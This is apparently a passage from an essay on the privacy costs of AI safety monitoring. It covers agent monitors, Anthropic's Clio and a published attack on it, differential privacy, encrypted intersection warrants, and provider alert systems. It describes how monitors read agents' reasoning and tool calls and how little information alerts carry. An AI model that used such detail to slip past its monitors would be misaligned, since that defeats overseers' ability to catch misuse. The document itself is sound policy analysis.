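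OpenAI has extended a similar monitor to customers who use GPT-6 Astra as an agent. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and all of the conversation's inputs and outputs. It can pause or end the session, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams.

| Material | Agent working inside OpenAI | Agent working for a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and tool calls | Automated investigators; staff paged after an alert | Automated monitor; in some products, the user after a pause |
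| Written reasoning | Automated investigators; staff paged after an alert | Automated monitor |
| Instructions and results | Automated investigators; staff paged after an alert | Automated monitor; the user |
| Activations | Classifiers | Classifiers that look for misuse |

The table assumes the paged staff read the full record, which they would probably need to do to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI's staff may also review a customer's account if it raises enough concern about biological, chemical or cyber misuse. Under zero data retention, they can't view the customer's content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse.

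Outsiders occasionally get access too. After the Hugging Face hack, investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators spent roughly $400,000 using AI models to help analyse the evidence.

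### One agent and one inbox

According to Grafana, its software for monitoring AI agents receives system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), messages, tool calls and tool results. The software captures the prompts and messages unaltered, including any sensitive information.

Suppose Daniel, who works for an insurance firm, asks an agent to deal with his urgent mail and arrange a memory test for his father. He has 40 unread messages from 40 people. The agent's log might contain these lines:

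| Log line | Whose data it contains |
|---|---|
| Instruction: answer anything urgent and arrange Dad's memory test | Daniel and his father |
| Tool call: list unread mail | Daniel |
| Tool result: 40 names and subject lines | Daniel's 40 correspondents |
| Tool result: his sister's email about their father's symptoms and the doctor's advice | The sister, the father and the doctor |
| Tool result: a colleague's payroll form with her Social Security number | The colleague |
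| Reasoning: the father may have dementia, so the sister's email comes first | The father and the sister |
| Tool call: find a free hour on Thursday | Daniel and anyone he is meeting that day |
| Tool call: send the sister the date | Daniel, the sister and the father |

Full monitoring of this agent processes data about at least 43 people, and only Daniel chose to use the agent. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *AI Agents Demand Data Access Raising Privacy Concerns* (2025) that a user can consent for himself but not for the people who write to him. The same problem arises if a coding agent opens a customer database to fix a bug.

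The colleague's payroll form is realistic. RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* gives a similar example, in which an agent reading a user's email finds a Social Security number and then stores or shares it. A monitor that keeps complete logs makes another copy of the number.

The line of reasoning is more troubling because it adds a possible diagnosis to the log that was in none of the emails. The agent inferred dementia from the sister's description of the symptoms. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the concern that AI tools will generate new datasets about people and store them out of those people's reach. A log like Daniel's is one of these datasets, and his father, whom it describes most intimately, doesn't know it exists.

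Activations are numbers, but they can still reveal information about users. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn activations into a written description and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. The descriptions revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that could be inferred from the conversation. A developer who reads a model's internals to find out what it is planning may therefore also learn what it has inferred about the user.

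In January 2026, Sheahan described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* how OpenAI can detect a model's mistakes from the way users respond to them. Testing a monitor can also require records of real use. OpenAI replayed 5,000 requests from its employees' traffic, with identifying details removed, to see how often an automated reviewer would block ordinary work.

So the missing premise is false for most working agents, and monitoring them partly monitors the people whose data they handle. This doesn't make the monitoring wrong. Daniel's colleague would presumably want something to stop the agent from forwarding her payroll form to a stranger, and a monitor can't do that without reading the log. Her interest in that protection justifies checking what the agent does with her form, but not letting an engineer browse through it.

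It also matters whom she could complain to. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, considers it essential to identify the data controllers for agents, the organisations legally responsible for deciding how personal data is used. In Daniel's case, the controller could be his employer, the agent's provider, the company that stores the logs, or some combination of them.

### Turning the tools on people

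Like a chat classifier, a monitor for agents can serve a new purpose after a small edit to its prompt. An employer might install it to check whether an agent exceeded its instructions, and later use it to find employees who seem to be looking for another job.

Agent logs reveal more about an employee than work email, which employers in many places can already read. His emails show what he told other people, while his instructions to an agent also show what he is working on, what he finds difficult and what he would rather not do himself. Skyflow, which sells data-privacy software and so has a commercial interest in the problem, points out that the logs combine all of this into one record about one person, and that engineers, support staff and quality reviewers routinely open it.

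A better reply is that the two questions treat the user differently. Asking whether an agent departed from its instructions takes the employee's instructions as the standard, so the employee isn't under suspicion. Suppose Daniel tells the agent to send a customer list to his private address, and it does. A monitor limited to that first question should raise no alert, because the agent followed its instructions. If it does raise one, it is monitoring staff, which may be legitimate but needs a separate justification and separate notice to employees. A company could easily check which kind of monitor it has by running a few cases like this.

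The boundary between monitoring AI systems and monitoring people is less clear with customers' agents, because providers also look for users who are misusing the model. OpenAI, for example, uses activation classifiers to catch harmful content. A classifier that detects when a model is about to write malware also gives information about the user's request, so calling it "AI monitoring" shouldn't exempt it from the standards for monitoring people.

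The other objection is to the second premise. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, in "Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?" (2025), include surveillance among the safety measures that would raise ethical questions if applied to humans or animals. They argue that AI systems might have morally relevant interests, which creates a real though moderate tension. But even if they have interests, it's far from obvious that privacy is one of them, and people in dangerous jobs accept close monitoring without losing their moral status. The possibility of such interests is a reason not to monitor agents without a purpose, but a much weaker reason to leave an agent unobserved while it controls someone's email.

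### Watching actions and locking content

Airlines record pilots' voices on every flight, but US law forbids accident investigators to publish the recordings, and they release only the relevant parts of a transcript. A similar compromise for agents would let a company watch an agent's actions continuously but require a stated reason to open the human content involved. In Daniel's case, the company could always see that the agent had listed his mail, read two messages and sent one reply, but it would need a stated reason to read the messages or the reply.

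Some monitoring software already works roughly like this. Sentry's *Data Privacy* explains that the company's tool, by default, collects only details such as the names of models and tools and how long each step took. It captures full prompts and responses only if the customer changes a setting. Changing it leaves sensitive data less protected, because the tool's automatic removal of card numbers and passwords doesn't cover some of the fields for agents, including the prompt.

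The rule fails almost immediately when it is applied to software as well as people. "Sent one email with an attachment" could describe the right action or a serious breach, depending on whether Daniel asked for it, and only his instructions can show that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. A monitor therefore has to follow the whole session, including the content.

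This leaves a weaker rule, under which software reads everything and people need a reason to look. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a strict form of it for business customers. Automated systems examine the content, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of a problem. They can't open the content unless the customer chooses to share it. The weaker rule protects against curious staff, but it requires accepting that a machine may read the father's symptoms.

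It also depends on separating actions from content, and the two are often mixed. Searching Daniel's inbox for "memory clinic" is an action, but the search term reveals the family's secret. A filename or the address on an outgoing email can do the same. The agent's written reasoning is even harder to classify, because it is the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do but also contains speculation about dementia. Companies should treat both these details and the reasoning as content by default, and leave only the type of action, its time and whether it was permitted openly visible. Developers will be under pressure to leave more visible, because recent models are becoming harder to monitor and overseers want every clue they can get.

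Staff who have 30 minutes to decide whether an agent is stealing data can't wait for a committee to approve their request to read its log. They could still type a one-line reason before opening it and have someone check the reason the next day, as in the EU's rule for urgent facial recognition searches.

The most serious weakness is that the monitor supplies the reasons for opening logs. Suppose a provider runs a million sessions like Daniel's each day and its monitor flags one in a thousand. Staff then have a stated reason to open 1,000 logs a day, which could expose up to 43,000 people. Making the monitor twice as sensitive could double that number without any change to the rule. The reasons concern the agent, but almost everyone exposed is a bystander. Staff should therefore be able to open only the lines relevant to the alert, instead of the whole log. If the alert is about the reply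 to Daniel's sister, the reviewer needs to see that reply, the instruction behind it and perhaps the sister's email, but not the colleague's payroll form.

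## Technical limits on what a search can return

Rules about who may open a log apply only after a search has found it. Engineers can also design the search to return less. For example, a provider that wants to know how many people ask its chatbot for tax advice needs a count, not their names or conversations.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their chats. It now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

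1. **Extracting facets.** A small model reads each conversation and records a few attributes, such as the language and what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. **Clustering.** A program converts each summary of a request into an embedding of 768 numbers and groups similar ones. It assigns every summary to the nearest of several thousand centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
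3. **Minimum group sizes.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Without the limit on accounts, one talkative user could form a group alone.
4. **Summarising.** A stronger model reads 50 summaries from inside the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a short description that fit only the first set.
5. **Automated privacy check.** Another model scores each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes descriptions that score below 3, the level at which one might fit a few thousand people.

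Analysts see only the descriptions that remain, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones. The scan itself is as thorough as any in this field, because a model reads every sampled conversation in full. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at only $48.81.

"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" reports a test of Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic, against 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set of harmful conversations, the kind that matter most to a safety team, its accuracy fell to 84 per cent, partly because Claude is evasive about such material.

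A model checked the output of each stage for private information, using a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It found some in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, 1.5 per cent of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model had been right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test cases. But if each group held about 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, there were only about 50 descriptions to check. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of almost 6 per cent.

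Even the research version of Clio required people to read some real chats. To check its summaries, reviewers opened 200 chats, half of them chosen at random from ordinary use.

### An attack on Clio

An average leak rate is also a poor guide to what happens when someone tries to cause a leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. They assumed an attacker who could add conversations to the data and who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker could extract the target's medical history from the group descriptions in up to 65 per cent of cases, and was almost never wrong when confident. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer targets when Clio processed more chats, but it remained precise.

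Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was in practice, and described mitigations it was exploring. It has since opened the tool to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed studies and Anthropic collected the data for them. Outside auditors of the pilot could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors didn't consider a malicious researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who plants conversations and then reads the published results. They think Clio's protection now depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations. The criticism is fair, but nobody has shown that the attack works against the live system.

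### The version for enforcement

Anthropic also uses Clio, with fewer protections, to find people who break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these safety runs don't use the minimum group sizes or the automated privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that the results "can be linked back to individual accounts". Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results.

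One Clio safety run found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they exposed a spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic could not have stopped it with a tool that never linked conversations to accounts. It doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a Clio group. A person has to investigate first.

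Safety runs can start from very broad questions. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations that related to American politics or voting "even if only loosely". Clio grouped them, and staff looked through the groups for signs of abuse. When a group looked suspicious, they often ran Clio again, read some of the conversations and, if warranted, removed accounts. Most of the people selected had discussed politics without doing anything suspicious. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policies forbid.

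The research version can produce harmless statistics from the same kind of data. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 per cent of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 per cent broke the company's election rules. If the whole sample was American, 0.002 per cent is about five conversations. Readers can't tell from the published percentage whose conversations these were, but a safety run on the same data could identify the users.

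The term "privacy-preserving" accurately describes only some uses of Clio. Its two versions scan conversations in much the same way but differ in settings that Anthropic controls. A user can't tell which version has processed her conversations.

### Differential privacy

Clio's safeguards depend on models following their instructions. Differential privacy instead guarantees mathematically that the results are almost equally likely whether or not any one record is in the data.

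Let *D* be a set of conversations, and let *D*′ be the same set with one conversation added or removed. A randomised procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, one conversation can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 5, it can make a result 148 times as likely, which is a much weaker guarantee. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit, and many procedures set it to zero.

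The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise to the results. For a simple count, the typical error is about 1.4/ε, or 14 when ε is 0.1. If 40,000 conversations are about tax, the provider might publish 40,011, which is just as useful. The same noise would hide a single conversation about a rare disease.

An analyst could try to remove the noise by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. If each answer has fresh noise, this works:

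| Times asked, at ε = 0.1 each | Typical error of the average | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 1,000 |

After 10,000 answers the analyst knows the exact count, but the total ε has risen to a level at which the guarantee is worthless. Under the basic composition rule, the privacy losses of separate queries on the same data add up:

ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

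This makes a privacy budget possible. If the data's custodian sets a budget of 1 and deducts 0.1 for each question, analysts get ten questions and the system refuses the eleventh. Unlike particularity, a budget limits the total privacy loss, even if every question looks harmless. But this works only if the budget doesn't renew. A budget of 1 that starts again each month allows a loss of 12 over a year for records that stay in the data.

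### What the guarantee costs

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private system built to summarise chatbot use at Google. The system groups conversations around cluster centres with added noise, then drops groups whose size is too small after noise is added to the count. A model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final descriptions receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations, so it can't reveal a user's secret even if it fails to follow its instructions.

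Researchers tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. The ε totals below include the privacy loss from building the keyword list and measuring group sizes.

| Total ε | How much likelier one conversation can make a result | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 91% |
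| 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 times | 27% |
| 5 | 148 times | 8% |

The number of groups also fell, from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system filed the question under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". AI judges still preferred Urania's summaries 62 to 70 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more likely than the AI judges to notice the missing detail.

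*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to the grouping step, which can become close to random when the noise is large. In the paper's newer system, a model proposes topics from a noisy count of keywords. A tighter privacy setting leaves fewer keywords and makes the topics broader, but the topics still make sense. If no keywords survive, the model guesses what people talk about. The system repeats the process to divide topics into subtopics, and each level of detail uses more of the budget.

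Larger samples help too, because the noise stays the same size while the counts grow. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. Their total ε was at most 0.04, so no single conversation could make any result more than about 1.04 times as likely. They could still report that nearly 80 per cent of the conversations about social media trends asked for images that included people. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used, such as the share of adjectives in their prompts.

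Random sampling probably helped achieve such a low figure, since a conversation can't affect the results if the system didn't select it. For example, if a procedure with an ε of 1.6 runs on a secret random sample of one conversation in 100, its ε for the full collection is about 0.04.

The privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a person with many conversations in the data. For someone with 100 conversations, the combined ε could be 4, which allows their data to make a result up to about 55 times as likely. A daily user would need protection for all their conversations together, which Liu and colleagues list as an open problem.

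### Why it cannot name a suspect

A differentially private system can't reliably pick out one person, because its results can depend only slightly on any one person's data. Suppose police want a system that names a poisoner with 95 per cent probability if his one incriminating conversation is in the data. With an ε of 1 and a δ of zero, the system must also name him at least 35 per cent of the time even if the conversation is missing. With Google's ε of 0.04, that figure rises to at least 91 per cent, so an investigator who got his name would learn almost nothing from it.

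The method therefore works well for questions such as how many people ask about poisons and whether that number is rising. A provider can use it to decide which safeguards to improve. To trace a result to a particular account, the provider needs a different tool.

### Intersection warrants

Private set intersection can return individual names. It lets parties who each hold a list find the entries that appear on all the lists without revealing the rest.

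Around 2010, robbers known as the High Country Bandits held up a series of rural banks in the American West. The FBI obtained tower dumps for several of the robberies, which gave it the numbers of everyone whose phone had been nearby, well over 100,000 in all. It found a suspect by looking for a phone that appeared in more than one dump. Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* describes the technique as effective but a significant infringement of privacy.

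Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum's *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* proposes comparing phone numbers in encrypted form. The protocol needs secret keys and a form of encryption in which the keys can be applied in any order with the same result. Ordinary hashes would not be enough, because there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and anyone with a fast computer could hash them all and look up the number behind any hash.

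In a toy version, each agency encrypts a number by raising it to the power of a secret key and taking the remainder after division by 23. One agency's key is 3 and another's is 7. If a phone's number is 5, the first agency turns it into 10, and the second turns 10 into 14. In the opposite order, 5 becomes 17 and then 14. A phone that appears in two dumps therefore ends up with the same code in both, whichever agency handled it first. The agencies can compare the codes without knowing the numbers, and then decrypt only those that appear in every dump. Real systems use enormous numbers so that nobody can work out the keys.

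Intersection can exclude innocent people very quickly. Suppose a region has 4 million phones, and each dump contains 40,000 of them at random. The expected number of innocent phones in every dump is then:

| Dumps compared | Innocent phones in all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.04 |

Real dumps would overlap more than random ones. Police may also accept a partial match, in case the robber left his phone at home once. In this example, searching for phones that appear in at least three of the four dumps would return the phones of about 16 innocent people.

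Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, extended the idea to contact chaining, which follows links from a known suspect to their contacts, then to those contacts' contacts, and so on. In tests, they traced three steps of contacts in under two minutes, producing 27,000 encrypted entries. They could then take lists totalling 150,000 entries and find the common ones within ten minutes, so computing time is a poor reason to give police the full lists.

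An intersection is a large improvement on an ordinary tower dump because the police never receive uninvolved people's data in readable form, provided the agencies don't pool their keys. In an ordinary tower dump the police do receive that data, and Massachusetts courts require a plan for disposing of it.

### Searching a network for targets

Even a correct list of suspects can expose someone who isn't on it. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of a patient with a rare, stigmatised disease who has talked to two doctors. One is an uncle who specialises in the disease, and the other is a local doctor. Police arrest both for fraud related to the disease. Neighbours wonder what connects the two doctors, and may guess that it is the patient and that the patient has the disease.

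*Private Algorithms for the Protected in Social Network Search*, by Kearns, Roth and colleagues, presents a way to search for targets without revealing such links. It divides the population into a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease, and a protected group, which is everyone else. The searcher starts from known targets and ranks other people by how closely they are connected to those targets, adding some random noise to the ranking. An investigation then determines whether each highly ranked person is a target. Anyone confirmed as a target is added to the known targets, and the search continues.

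The noise provides differential privacy only for protected people. In the doctors' case, the patient adds one to the number of contacts the doctors share. Noise larger than that makes it unclear whether the patient had anything to do with the second arrest. Targets don't get this protection, so the method can name them, which ordinary differential privacy can't do.

The guarantee protects people from those who see the published list or the arrests, but not from the searcher, who, as *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015) states, has direct access to the whole network. Innocent people who rank highly are still investigated, though their names never appear on the list.

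### Broad questions pass through intact

| Method | Scanned | Returned | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio for research | Everyone in the sample | Descriptions of groups | Nobody in normal use |
| Clio for safety | Everyone in the sample | Groups that staff can link to accounts | Users whose chats staff decide to read |
| Differentially private statistics | Everyone in the sample | Noisy totals | Nobody |
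| Intersection warrant | Every phone in the dumps | Phones in all the dumps | Owners of those phones |
| Kearns and colleagues' search | Everyone in the network | People with close ties to known targets | Everyone investigated |

None of these methods greatly reduces the number of people scanned, and none checks whether the query is fair. Intersecting the tower dumps from three protests would produce a list of regular protesters, with the same cryptographic protection for everyone else. Kearns and colleagues' algorithm requires its user to define who counts as a target, and a government could choose trade unionists instead of terrorists. An employer could use differential privacy to learn that about 600 of the 2,000 workers at one warehouse are discussing a union, and could then close the warehouse without the search revealing any worker's name.

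Engineers can build in some protection against broad searches. For example, an intersection system could count the matches first and refuse to decrypt them if there were more than 20. This would stop a search that matched half a city's residents, but not one that matched the 12 people who had attended all three protests.

Limits on what officials may search for have to come from somewhere else, such as the law. In 1984 Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could instantly detect whether a person was carrying cocaine, and thought it mattered whether police used it randomly or selectively. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) takes up his example and argues that such a search is reasonable only if officials conduct it even-handedly, and that they may arrest a person it identifies only if that person's conduct is bad enough to deserve imprisonment.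 A search for people who attended three protests chosen for their politics would not be even-handed, and attendance would not justify an arrest. But the rule about arrests would not stop an official who only wants a list of who attended.

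## Technical limits on who holds the data and the keys

Anthropic can switch off Clio's privacy checks for a safety run because it holds the conversations, decides what to look for and reads the results. A safer design divides these powers so that no single party has all three. Companies similarly bar the employee who approves an invoice from making the payment.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Each system divides the powers for business customers. Both companies were responding to the problem behind Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which is that some attacks are visible only across many requests.

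| | Holds the stored data | Writes the query | Reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, for direct customers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Private Safety Processing | Customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | OpenAI | Customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets its category and severity |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Anthropic | Customer |

In all three arrangements, software still scans everyone's conversations, and the provider still decides what to scan for. The new systems mainly change who can open a conversation afterwards.

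### One stolen key, two systems

Suppose a thief steals an insurance firm's API key, the password that lets its programs use a model. On Monday he asks the model about a weakness in a company's software, and on Thursday about remote access and which security tools might detect it. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters much the same example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Either conversation alone could come from a student or a security tester.

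With Private Safety Processing, the conversations stay in storage that the firm controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that its staff don't have. Automated software examines the two conversations together and raises an alert. The firm receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, such as "cyber misuse, high", which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The firm can look up the conversations, find that none of its staff wrote them and cancel the key used to send them. If OpenAI has already suspended the account, the firm can appeal by sharing the conversations.

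Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends conversations to the firm's own cloud storage. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. Automated systems read a rolling window of traffic, which drops the oldest conversations as new ones arrive. When these systems link conversations from different days, they create a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The firm's security team collects the case and looks up the transcripts. The team then reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

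Both designs work well when a key is stolen, because the customer is the victim and can use its staff lists and login records to identify the thief. A reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI could see that the chats were suspicious but might not be able to tell who had written them.

The systems differ in what the provider learns. OpenAI always receives a signal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes flags that go directly to the customer but doesn't explain what Anthropic learns if the customer never reports back. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so it can enforce its rules.

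### What a customer's key controls

Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes a key that the customer creates in its own cloud account and Anthropic uses to encrypt the data, so the customer is not the only party that can use it. The customer's cloud provider logs every use. The log can show when Anthropic used the key, but not what its software was searching for.

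A bank that accepts a scan for cyberattacks therefore can't refuse a scan for something else without withdrawing the key, which would stop all scanning. The bank would then probably lose access to the most capable models, because Anthropic makes retention a condition of using them.

The separation is also less clear when a customer reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Pogorelec reports that Amazon operates the safeguards there. If the customer also keeps its conversations and keys with Amazon, Amazon runs the computers for all three. The customer controls the settings, and Amazon's staff aren't supposed to be able to read the conversations, but the customer has to trust Amazon to keep its own services separate.

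Customers also have to opt in to each of these protections separately. A firm that chooses customer-owned storage, but not customer-managed keys or fully automated review, may still leave Anthropic's reviewers with a way to read its conversations.

### The state of each rollout

OpenAI planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September 2026, but neither the paper nor a launch announcement seems to have appeared by early December. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The Next Web pointed out that, until the paper appears, outsiders can't check OpenAI's central claim that the system finds patterns across conversations without any employee reading them.

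Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. It covers Claude on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, with Microsoft's still to come.

Anthropic's announcement didn't give the length of the rolling window. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the length matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spreading out requests. The window is most likely 30 days, because Anthropic's *API and data retention* requires 30-day retention wherever the company offers these models. Neither company's announcement explains how the software identifies related conversations or how often it raises false alarms.

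A more serious question is whether Anthropic can keep flagged conversations. Under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement" in its documentation, Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention, but it doesn't state whether this applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. If it does, Anthropic could keep the conversations that a customer would most want to control. Anthropic's promise to keep no copies suggests that this right doesn't apply, but a bank would be wise to get that in its contract.

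The arrangement also doesn't cover some features. When Claude runs code for a customer, for example, Anthropic can keep data from that session for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the system to block such features. A programmer who adds one could move some of the firm's data outside the arrangement's protection without noticing.

Both companies make exceptions for legal duties. OpenAI makes one for suspected child abuse images because US law requires providers to report them. The exception is reasonable, but it shows a limit of customer-held keys. They protect conversations only in storage, because the model has to read each prompt to answer it. The provider's software can copy an image at that moment, and only the software's design prevents it from copying anything else.

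### Who is left out

Neither system covers consumers. OpenAI's excludes its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic offers its system only to organisations, and designed it with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These customers could refuse to buy models that came with a retention rule they disliked, which gives them much more influence than an individual subscriber who objects.

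Even within a covered company, the customer is the employer, not the employee who typed the messages. An employer that previously had zero data retention and kept no logs of its own may, under the new systems, hold weeks of its employees' conversations with an AI model in searchable form. It could search them for any purpose, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would necessarily know. The ability to run dragnet searches would then have moved from the provider to the employer. Many employers already log their staff's work, but those that chose to keep nothing now have to store conversations if they want to use the most capable Claude models.

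### Five bits

The system protects customers partly by limiting what OpenAI's staff learn from an alert. If it had eight categories of misuse and four levels of severity (OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the real numbers), there would be 32 possible alerts. The category and severity together would then carry at most five bits of information (log₂ 32 = 5), far less than the roughly 33 bits needed to single out one person in the world.

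But OpenAI also has to know which account an alert concerns so that it can suspend the account, and it can record when the alert arrived.

| What OpenAI learns | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Category and severity | 32 | 5.0 |
| Which of 10,000 business customers | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Which minute of a 30-day month | 43,200 | 15.4 |
| Total | | 33.7 |

The category and severity supply only about a seventh of this information. Comparing the time with other records can reveal whom an alert concerns. If an alert arrives at 3:12 a.m., when only one of the firm's programmers is working, it probably concerns that programmer.

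Repeated alerts reveal more than a single alert. If the system can send one alert a day, each day has 33 possible outcomes, including no alert, so 30 days can carry up to 30 × log₂ 33, or about 151 bits. The real figure would be much lower because most days would bring no alert. But a series that moves from "suspicious" to "severe" over a week still shows how someone's work developed.

The number of bits in an alert also doesn't measure how much it can hurt someone. An alert that reads "Biological weapons, highest severity" takes only five bits but could end a researcher's career.

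The calculation also leaves out the power to redefine the categories. If OpenAI changed the third category from "malware" to "contact with journalists", each alert would still carry five bits, and even one bit would be enough to mark someone as a likely leaker. A dishonest engineer could also use the alerts as a code. Five bits allow 32 values, more than enough for the alphabet, so ten alerts could spell out a ten-letter password. Limiting the size of alerts therefore also requires fixed categories and a cap on the number of alerts, much as a privacy budget caps the number of questions. Customers could check both if they received a copy of every alert sent to OpenAI.

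### How an enclave proves what it is running

A customer needs to know which program is reading its conversations before it can know what a scan looks for. Enclaves and attestation can help identify that program. An enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. Attestation is a cryptographic statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the program running in an enclave.

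Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains why AI companies are interested in enclaves. A model needs its input in readable form, and methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. An enclave keeps the readable copy in a part of the computer that even the operating system can't inspect.

Neither company mentioned enclaves when it announced its system. However, OpenAI has a team working on them, led by Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk that presents them as a way to support safety checks without routine human access. In a typical design, attestation would work like this:

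1. The provider builds the scanning program and gives the customer its hash, which changes if anyone alters the program.
2. When the computer starts, the hardware calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads, including the start-up code, the operating system and the scanning program. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The customer's key service sends the enclave a random number. The hardware adds it to the measurements and signs them both with a secret key of its own. The random number shows that the statement is new and not a copy of an old one.
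4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expects. The chip's manufacturer, or in some clouds the cloud company, vouches for the signing key.
5. If everything matches, the key service releases the key that decrypts the conversations, in a form that only this enclave can open. If anything differs, it refuses.

The customer learns that genuine hardware is running a program with a particular hash. The hash doesn't reveal what it does, so somebody has to read the code to find out whether the program looks for malware or for union members.

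Language models mostly run on AI chips separate from the computer's main processor. Conversations travel between the two, so the design has to protect both chips and the connection. Some AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, have this kind of protection built in.

### Broken chips, updates and closed code

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow extracted the secret keys that Intel processors used to sign attestations. In October 2025 another group published TEE.fail, which recovered secret keys, including some used for attestation, from up-to-date server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with an attestation key can sign a false statement about what a computer is running, and a customer's key service would accept it.

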